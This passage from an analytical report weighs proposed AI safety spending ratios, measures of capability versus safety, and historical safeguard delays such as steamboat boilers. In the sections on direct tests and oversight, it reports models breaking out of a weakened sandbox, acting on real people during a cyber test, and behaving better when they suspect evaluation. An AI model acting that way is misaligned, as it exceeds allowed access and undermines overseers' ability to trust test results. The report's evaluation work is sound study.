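Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent is far below the shares that prominent researchers have asked AI companies to spend on safety. The best-known request is for one third. OpenAI promised a fifth in 2023, and a proposal from November 2026 would set the share at a quarter. These shares apply to different totals, so the largest share is not necessarily the most demanding.

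### One third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Bengio and Hinton are two of the founders of modern AI, and their co-authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. They released the paper a week before Britain's AI Safety Summit, according to PYMNTS's *Top AI Researchers Demand One-Third of Funding for AI Safety & Regulation* (2023). The journal *Science* published it in May 2024.

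Their main reason is that safety research is neglected. They estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, and they argue that more research may make progress on many problems because so few people have tried. This is a good argument for spending more than companies do now, but it would support a tenth or a half just as well as a third. The only explanation they give for the number is that a third would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If the other two thirds all went to capability research, it would still get twice as much as safety.

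Bengio and colleagues also define safety research broadly. Their nine research areas include reducing bias, making models more reliable in new situations, and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. Anthropic's 6 percent excludes any work that also improves capability, so under their definition the company's share may be higher, and thus closer to a third.

Suppose a company uses 6 of every 100 units of research compute for safety and wants to reach a third. It could leave capability research at 94 units and raise safety to 47, almost eight times as much. Or it could keep the total at 100 and move 27 units to safety, which would cut capability research by 29 percent. A ratio alone allows either option, but only the second slows development. Bengio and his co-authors were probably not asking for a third of computing power, because their call covers whole budgets, including salaries,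 and they write that more computing power alone will not solve these problems.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, made a similar request after a meeting in Oxford. IDAIS (2023) asked leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety alone. The participants also wanted governments to fund academic and nonprofit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion" (quoted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). They did not specify which budget the governments' proportion would apply to. A third of a government's AI research budget might be much less than a third of a frontier developer's.

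### What lawmakers have proposed

The AI Futures Project has suggested legal minimums of 25 percent of compute for safety research and 70 percent for outside customers. Lawmakers have been more interested in other tools. In December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). It would limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving developers can use for recursive self-improvement, and a state agency would adjust the limits every quarter.

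The bill's ratio caps one kind of capability research, so a developer could comply by moving the compute to serving customers, without adding anything to safety. The bill is too new to have a track record.

US senators discussed a "duty of care" for AI developers in September 2026. Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This is a standard for conduct, which a company could meet with a large or small safety budget.

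### OpenAI's 20 percent

A few months before the one-third call, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team would try to work out within four years how to align AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period.

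Compute mattered more to this plan than to most safety research because the team wanted to run its planned automated alignment researcher at very large scale. OpenAI did not explain why this would take 20 percent and not 10 or 40. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

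The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune, citing half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team never received anything close to the promised share in the company's quarterly compute budgets. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused.

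Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, and OpenAI's staff then forced Altman's return. Another source said the team had lacked compute from the start. The sources agreed that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

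In 2026, The New Yorker reported that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If those chips were half as powerful as the average, the team's share of real computing capacity would have been 0.5 to 1 percent.

OpenAI disputes that it broke the commitment. In a 2024 letter to US senators, it wrote that it had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the company over a "multi-year period", and that it was still honoring the commitment.

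The 2023 announcement supports only part of that. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so the compute was not only for the Superalignment team. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If the company now counts all its safety work toward the promise, the promise is much easier to keep.

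### How a fifth becomes 1 percent

Even as written, the promise was weaker than it sounded, because the 20 percent applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to count it. It could mean 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

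Suppose OpenAI's July 2023 chips could do 100 units of computing in a year. The generous reading gives safety 20 units every year, and the stingy one gives it 5. For a growth rate, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If OpenAI's total compute grew at that rate, safety's share would be:

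| Year of the pledge | Total compute | Share if safety gets 20 units a year | Share if safety gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 250 | 8% | 2% |
| Third | 625 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Fourth | 1,563 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| All four years | 2,538 | 3.2% | 0.8% |

The growth rate is for the whole industry, and OpenAI's may differ. If OpenAI's compute grew faster, safety's share of it would shrink faster.

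On the stingy reading, OpenAI could also keep its promise by providing nothing for three years and then all 20 units in the fourth, which would take only 1.3 percent of that year's compute. The four years end in July 2027, so nobody can show before then that OpenAI has broken the literal promise. But that defence is only technical. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and then turned down its requests for chips, which is hard to reconcile with how most readers would have understood the promise in 2023.

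A pledge of 20 percent of *each year's* compute would have avoided most of this. It would also have required far more compute, about 508 units over the four years instead of 80 or 20.

### A quarter by a score of 205

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, wants developers to commit to spending 25 percent of compute on safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more as capability rises further. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The record in early November 2026 was 174.

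ptd derives the score of 205 by comparing two disasters. It puts the damage from the Chernobyl nuclear accident at $700 billion and the damage from the most harmful AI attack so far, the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the theft scored 169. ptd assumes that every 5 points double the danger, because 5 points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks models could complete.

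Chernobyl cost about 117 to 233 times as much as the theft, or roughly seven to eight doublings. That adds 34 to 39 points to 169, giving a score between 203 and 208.

ptd admits that the assumption about danger is heavily simplified and inaccurate. It is also very sensitive. If the danger doubled every 3 points, AI would reach the Chernobyl level at about 190 to 193. If it doubled every 8, it would take until 224 or later. And a single theft says little about how much damage a model with a score of 169 could do, especially as people did much of the work.

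Even if the arithmetic is right, 205 is late. ptd expects that an AI attack could match the worst nuclear accident in history at that point, and cites an AI Futures Project estimate that AI will surpass top human experts at about 210. In Gan's models, that second point is the end of the takeoff period, and safety research did the most good at the beginning of the period. ptd accepts that the demand is "obviously, not enough" and looks like a "bad joke" beside stricter plans. The aim is a commitment that companies might accept and that could set a precedent for stronger ones.

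### Do nuclear plants spend a quarter on safety?

The 25 percent figure also comes from nuclear power. ptd writes that safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs, and picks the midpoint.

Safety retrofits made up at most about 14 percent of the final capital cost of early US nuclear plants, on average. As the reactor fleet grew and operators gained experience, they had to modify these plants. What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power* puts the average increase in capital costs from safety and operational retrofits at about 28 percent, but utilities started 38 percent of that work, by cost, to improve operations. If a plant originally cost 100, retrofits raised the cost to 128, and at most about 17 of the extra 28 were for safety.

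The full safety share must be higher, because the original 100 already included things like the containment building and emergency cooling. How much higher depends on how dual-purpose spending is counted, which is a problem for AI companies too. A containment building is plainly a safety cost, but a better pump may both prevent accidents and keep the plant running. A total of 20 to 30 percent is plausible but not well established.

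A bigger problem than the number is that the comparison involves different kinds of spending. Capital costs pay for equipment whose designers largely know how it works, such as a thick concrete shell around a reactor. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is the cost of protecting a finished model with misuse classifiers and security against hackers. Much of the safety compute in ptd's proposal would presumably go to research into protections that nobody has invented yet. A fairer comparison would be the share of nuclear *research* that went to safety.

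The nuclear share also resulted from safety requirements. Regulators decided what a plant had to withstand, engineers designed it to meet those requirements, and the cost followed from the design. If regulators had instead told utilities to spend 25 percent on safety, some plants would have had useless extra equipment and others would have been dangerous. The nuclear example therefore supports setting a safety standard more than setting a budget.

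### Has anyone derived a ratio?

To set a ratio based on need, someone would have to list the unsolved safety problems, estimate the cost of solving each in time, and divide the sum by the total budget. Bengio and his co-authors list the problems but don't estimate the costs. They say that some of the problems may need leaps of progress, and that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time. A cost estimate for a breakthrough would be mostly guesswork.

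Economists have also asked how much safety is worth. In the cautious example described earlier, Charles Jones's formula gave a recommended spending level of 1.8 percent of national income when the effectiveness of spending was 0.01. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, which argues for more spending by comparing AI risk with military risk, includes a step in which 10 percent more spending cuts AI risk by at least 5 percent, an effectiveness of at least 0.5. With an effectiveness of 0.5 and the same 1 percent risk, Jones's formula gives 47 percent of national income.

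The 47 percent figure is unrealistic, since returns would fall long before spending reached that level. But the gap between 1.8 and 47 percent shows how little we can conclude from a derivation while the effectiveness of safety spending is unknown. Both figures are also shares of a whole economy's income, so a company cannot use the formula to divide its research budget. Even 1.8 percent of US income is more than $500 billion a year, many times Anthropic's entire compute bill.

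Gan's model of compute allocation produces shares for a single developer. Safety gets 14.8 percent when customers bear the cost, but that figure depends on how much they are willing to give up, and it would be the same even if safety research were hopeless.

Each derived ratio therefore rests on a guess about how well safety research works or on a political choice about what to sacrifice. Gan's results suggest that the ratio should not be constant, because a safety share that started high and then fell lowered the risk more than a constant share did, at the same cost to customers. ptd instead proposes raising the share as models get stronger. That would make sense if researchers can learn much more from strong models than from weak ones, an assumption that Gan's main scenario does not include.

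### The case for a round number

A spending ratio can be useful even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. Speed limits are round numbers too, and drivers are safer with one than with an instruction to drive sensibly. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can agree to spend a third on safety more easily than they can agree on a model of catastrophe. The scientists at Oxford managed to agree on a number, even though they needed wording that both Chinese and Western participants would accept.

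With a numerical promise, people can also check whether a company kept it. If OpenAI had promised only to take superintelligence seriously, Kahn's sources could have complained about its priorities, but they could not have said that it delivered a small fraction of what it promised. A safety team can also cite a published share when it argues with product teams over chips. This did not work for the Superalignment team, whose share had no yearly schedule and no outside auditor. Companies can fix both problems, and Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators monitor its compute allocation would provide the outside audit.

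Picking an imperfect ratio may also do little harm. Gan found that a regulator who doesn't know how safety research works can divide compute almost as well as one who does. The exception was safety work that also advances capability, and this exception is serious because so much safety work does.

### The case against

The easiest way to meet a ratio is to relabel existing work as safety. In the invented disclosure discussed earlier, a company raised its safety share of research compute from about 6 to 22 percent by counting misuse classifiers and instruction training. This closed more than half the gap to a one-third share without any new experiments.

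Westover and Sheffield suggest that, if their definition of capability work proves too hard to apply, regulators could stop exempting narrow safety work and count it as capability work. That would protect a cap on capability research, but it would defeat the purpose of a minimum for safety research, because the work the minimum is meant to encourage would no longer count towards it.

A ratio also doesn't measure quality. A careless experiment on a thousand chips counts a thousand times as much as a brilliant one on a single chip, so a company under pressure to reach its target has a reason to prefer wasteful methods. Once the company reaches the target, the ratio gives it no reason to add safety research, even if its own tests show that the next model is dangerous.

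Spending a third of research compute on safety also raises the question of who would do the work. If Anthropic spends around $400 million a quarter on safety compute, and that is 6 percent of its research compute, a third would be about $2.2 billion a quarter, or almost $9 billion a year. The world had roughly 600 technical AI safety researchers in 2025. If all of them worked at Anthropic, each would have about $15 million of compute a year. A developer that raised the share from 6 percent to a third within one year, while its research compute quadrupled, would have to find good uses for 22 times as much safety compute.

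AI agents could use much of the compute set aside for safety research, as OpenAI proposed in 2023, though people would still have to choose the questions and check the answers. The worry about giving safety research too much compute is theoretical for now. The one safety team known to have been publicly promised a large amount kept asking for more during the short time it existed. Raising the share in steps, with time between them to hire and train people, would make it possible to find out how much compute safety research can use.

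## Measures of whether safeguards keep up with capabilities

Budgets can't show whether safety work succeeds, so researchers also need measures of results. They have several measures of capabilities, and most show that progress has sped up since 2024, though they give different dates and sizes for the change. There are fewer measures of safety, and some of them turn out to measure capability.

### How fast capabilities are rising

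A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions or tasks, is useful only for a while. Epoch AI finds that models tend to reach the top scores within one to three years. The group's Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks, nearly 40 when Epoch AI introduced it. The index gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that

expected score = f(steepness × (ability − difficulty))

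where f is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once, so it can compare an old model with a new one that never took the same tests. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

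In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. At 14 points a year, a score starting from the 137 of o1-mini, one of those first models, would have reached about 167 by November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

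METR measures capability by a model's time horizon, which is its estimate of the length of task that the model completes half the time. It bases task length on how long skilled people take, timing them on a range of tasks. A figure in hours is easier to grasp than an index score, but METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the newsletter Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

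Long horizons on tests may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. METR's *Notes* give similar evidence on a smaller scale: software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic checks.

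Pretraining loss can be measured without test questions. Companies first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

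The sevenfold acceleration starts from a very low rate. Perplexity, which can be read as the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing among, had been falling by about 2 percent a year and now falls by about 14 percent (assuming natural logarithms). The jump may also be a one-off. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the gains from two years of ordinary research may have arrived at once. OpenAI's data fit this account. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

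Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. The second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems and use tools. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but index scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) tried to separate the two sources of progress using 19 models that anyone can download. Among models with equal loss, index scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best of these models.

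This may be why the Epoch index and METR's capability index show no break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll, is that models also differ in how well they use longer answers. Anthropic's loss, which Kaplan published in December, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

Industry-wide averages can hide what happens inside each company. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's index scores each sped up once, to about twice their earlier rate, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems helping with AI research, but it could be the gain from reasoning models, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. If so, it is much weaker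 evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

In 2026, capability progress sped up sevenfold as measured by OpenAI's loss and about twofold by METR's estimate for Anthropic, while the industry-wide indices showed no similar acceleration. Anyone who wants safety to keep pace with capabilities therefore has to choose which measure of capability growth to use.

### When a safety score measures capability

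In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart, Adam Khoja and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks don't. They collected many language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then calculated one general capability score per model, using a statistical method that captures as much of the variation in the results as a single number can, in this case about three quarters. Finally, they checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by general capability.

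Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. More capable models did better on popular tests of truthfulness and ethical judgement, largely because these tests reward knowing facts and understanding the question. Scores on tests of social bias correlated much less with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, safety got worse as capability rose. The researchers use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, which a company can do without meaning to.

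Suppose models that score 130, 140 and 150 on a capability index get 60, 70 and 80 percent on a truthfulness test (the numbers are invented). If a new model scores 160 on the index and 90 percent on the test, its developer can truthfully announce a record safety score, but the earlier results already predict 90 percent. The developer could credit safety research with an improvement only if the score were above 90. A score that follows capability can't show that safety is catching up, because it would rise just as much if all safety work stopped.

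Such a test may still measure something people care about. A model that gets fewer facts wrong is safer to ask about medicine, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues argue that this kind of safety increases anyway as models improve, so it is a poor target for safety research and a poor measure of its progress. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability.

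Later work suggests a subtler way that capability could raise safety scores, by helping models recognise when they are being tested. In a November 2026 entry in METR's notes, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor describe using AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. If models behave better when they recognise a test, their alignment scores will rise as they get better at recognising tests, even if their behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

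### Direct tests of behaviour

Researchers can also put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and count how often it does. Anthropic did this with a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

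This appears to be the best recent evidence that safeguards can improve quickly. The rate fell by a factor of more than 12 within a few months, while models grew more capable. The drop isn't obviously safetywashing, since Mythos 5 was very capable and did badly.

But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

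The two figures come from different tests, but combining them gives an idea of how much suspicion could matter. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, the model suspects a test in 960 and breaks the rules in 31. If suspicion makes no difference, it would break the rules in about 3 percent of runs in real use. If it behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious, all 31 violations fall among the other 40 runs, so it breaks the rules in 78 percent of the runs where it isn't suspicious. Researchers can narrow this range by comparing runs where the model voices suspicion with runs where it doesn't, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

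An accident during testing provided some evidence of how a model behaves outside a closed environment. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic describes how UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the challenge and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. Because the usual safeguards were off, this rate is weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour.

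Anthropic and the institute investigated further and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why newer models did better: better training may have changed how the models behave, or the models may have detected that they were being evaluated. The fall in misbehaviour would be a large safety advance if training caused it, but hardly any advance if the models were responding to the evaluation.

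### Does alignment training carry over?

A developer could train a model directly on situations like those in a test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic did this with older Claude models. Scores on the test improved, but the models did no better in separate audits of their behaviour.

Less direct training worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. It also helped to train on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why. These results suggest that a model can learn something general from reasons and examples. Developers can check for this by testing the model in situations quite unlike its training. A developer that reports only the test it trained on could appear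 to make rapid safety progress without making any.

The results cover a few older models and a limited set of tests, and Anthropic's staff don't treat the problem as solved. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

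### Low risk because of limited capability

A developer can also make an overall argument that its models are safe, instead of scoring one behaviour at a time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this. The company argues, among other things, that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have come to light, and that monitoring would probably catch much of the harm. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their capabilities might change suddenly as they get larger.

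In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

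The review was fairly light. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. With more access, the reviewers might have judged the safeguards more fairly, but they might equally have found more problems, and the burden of proof lies with the developer.

Their reason for agreeing matters more here than the agreement. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, it will become less safe as its capabilities grow. A developer could publish "low risk" verdicts for years without improving its safeguards, until it built a model strong enough to need them. Under the sufficiency reading of "keep pace", such a developer is keeping pace now but has given no evidence that it will continue to.

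It is also hard to tell when a model has become that strong. A later METR team had much more access when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI taking over AI research. The team agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already, and a threshold gives little warning if outside experts can't tell afterwards whether a model has crossed it.

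### The oversight gap

As AI takes over more of AI research, safety depends partly on whether people can still check the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this. Several concern the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The metrics track a company's capacity for oversight separately, because it may have the staff and tools to check more than it does.

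Automation can narrow or widen the gap. AI agents leave detailed records, and a company can monitor them continuously, which people would never accept for themselves. AI can also help check the agents' work. But agents produce more work than people can read, some of it may be hard for anyone to understand, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to find mistakes in it.

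The gap between safeguards and capabilities can grow even when AI's error rate falls. Suppose a company's AI systems produce 1,000 pieces of research code a week, 5 percent of them faulty, and its staff can check 500. If staff pick at random and catch every fault in the code they check, they miss about 25 of the 50 faulty pieces. A year later, better systems produce 10,000 pieces a week, only 2 percent of them faulty. Staff still check 500, so they catch about 10 of the 200 faulty pieces and miss 190. To get back to missing 25, the company would need staff or trustworthy software to check 8,750 pieces a week.

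The table gives the metrics that bear most directly on whether safety keeps up.

| What to measure | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on safety research tasks and on capability research tasks | Which kind of research AI is likely to speed up more | Current tests mostly cover software engineering |
| Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, by team | Whether safety teams gain less than capability teams | People may misjudge their own productivity |
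| Share of staged sabotage attempts that monitoring catches | Capacity for oversight | Does not show whether models would try it unprompted |
| Share of AI-produced work with defects, by how closely people reviewed it | The oversight gap itself | Companies would have to track each piece of work |
| Number and severity of real attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight is needed | Depends on noticing the attempts |

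The last measure is easy to misread. If a company installs better monitoring and its count of incidents rises from 5 to 20, its models may be getting worse, or it may be detecting more of what they do. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together for reasons like this. They would worry, for example, if a company used AI for more of its important decisions while defects in AI-produced work were rising.

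Comparing AI's progress on safety research with its progress on capability research comes closest to a direct test of pace. If AI doubles the output of capability researchers but raises that of safety researchers by only 20 percent, safety is falling behind in relative terms even if budgets stay constant. Chan and colleagues also worry that safety research may speed up less because it is harder to measure. But it is unknown how much a given amount of research output improves safety.

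### No common unit

To say that safety is growing more slowly than capability, one has to measure both on the same scale. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the comparison as a simple subtraction:

gap = capability of AI systems − capacity to control them

The gap between capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster. But neither quantity has an agreed measure, so this formula is only shorthand. The best index score recently rose by 5 points and the rate of rule-breaking in Anthropic's sandbox test fell by 36 percentage points, but nobody can subtract one from the other or say which change was bigger.

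Whether safeguards appear to keep up can also depend on the scale used to measure capabilities. The Epoch index has risen steadily, by 14 points a year. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model can complete, as they once did, then that length grows about sevenfold each year. A safety score that rose by a steady amount each year would keep up with the index but fall further and further behind task length, although both measure the same models.

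Expected harm would be a better common unit because capability and safeguards both affect it. In its simplest form, it is the number of times a model misbehaves multiplied by the average damage per incident. Going by the sandbox test alone, Mythos 5.2 misbehaves about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5, so it could do up to about 12 times as much damage per incident before expected harm rose. For real use, researchers don't know how often a model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and they can't calculate the average damage from past cases because the worst kind has never happened.

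Even with a common unit, growth rates would not show whether capability stays within Carlsmith's safety range. Suppose that range extends to level 100 and the strongest model is at 20. A year later, the range extends to 110 and the strongest model is at 50. Capability has grown three times as fast as safety, but the model is still well within the range. If the range had instead started at 40 and the model at 45, equal growth would have kept the model outside it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that their gap can widen while control remains adequate, or hold steady at a level that was never safe.

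## How long safeguards lagged in earlier technologies

In earlier technologies, the delay between a danger and its safeguards has ranged from a few months to about half a century. In at least one case, recombinant DNA, the safeguards came first. Historians can date both the dangers and the safeguards of these technologies, but nobody can yet say how far AI safeguards lag behind AI capabilities.

### Steamboat boilers

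Engineers knew that high-pressure steam was dangerous before anyone used it widely. James Watt, whose engines ran at low pressure, opposed high-pressure engines because they were more likely to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers soon built them, as the computer scientist Nancy Leveson recounts in an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Watt's opposition had delayed these engines for a time, but it did little to help engineers understand boilers. They quickly learned how steam behaved in an engine's cylinder, but for decades knew very little about why boilers burst.

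Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat followed in 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. A year later, a panel in Philadelphia recommended pressure tests for boilers and two safety valves, one locked so the crew could not tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the panel. Congress required both measures 35 years after the panel recommended them.

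Part of the delay came from ignorance about why boilers exploded. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, began a long series of experiments, partly with federal money. Its researchers watched water boil in a glass boiler and blew up other boilers in a quarry. They found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, contrary to a popular theory that the water turned instantly into explosive steam. They also showed that a boiler could burst from a slow rise in pressure as well as from a sudden one.

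The institute reported its findings in 1836 and 1837, but few people on the rivers read them. It printed only 500 separate copies of the boiler report (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). In 1849 the government issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one. The research had taken about six years, and the results took about another twelve to reach a wide readership.

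Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed at least 150 people. The law required boiler inspections every six months but did not define a safe boiler. Owners paid the inspectors' fees and could choose among inspectors in different districts, so they went to lenient ones. Crew members whose negligence killed someone could face manslaughter charges, but Mashaw's *Administration and "The Democracy"* (2008) cites a count of only 18 prosecutions in the law's first ten years. Nine ended in convictions, and six of those convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled.

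The law of 1852 was much stricter. It created a federal inspection service, licensed engineers and pilots, and required inspectors to fill each boiler with water once a year and test it at one and a half times its working pressure. Langlois and colleagues' yearly figures for the western rivers give these totals:

| Period | Travel (billion person-miles) | Deaths from boiler explosions | Deaths per billion person-miles |
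|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 0.45 | 88 | 196 |
| 1848–1852 | 8.5 | 899 | 106 |
| 1853–1857 | 12.5 | 232 | 19 |

Steamboat owners told Congress in 1840 that their boats were constantly getting safer. They were right per mile travelled, but travel grew so much that ten times as many people died. Whether safety was keeping pace depended on whether it was measured by risk per mile or by total deaths.

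Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect on explosions and that the 1852 law had a large one. If the earlier trend had continued, explosions per mile would have been nearly three times as frequent between 1853 and 1860. But the rate was already falling before the 1852 law, thanks to many small improvements. One was an independently driven pump, which came into wide use shortly before 1852. Most explosions had happened at or near docks, because the older pump stopped feeding water to the boiler when the boat stopped. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. That is hard to establish, since the 10,000 copies, the new pumps and the law all arrived within a few years of one another.

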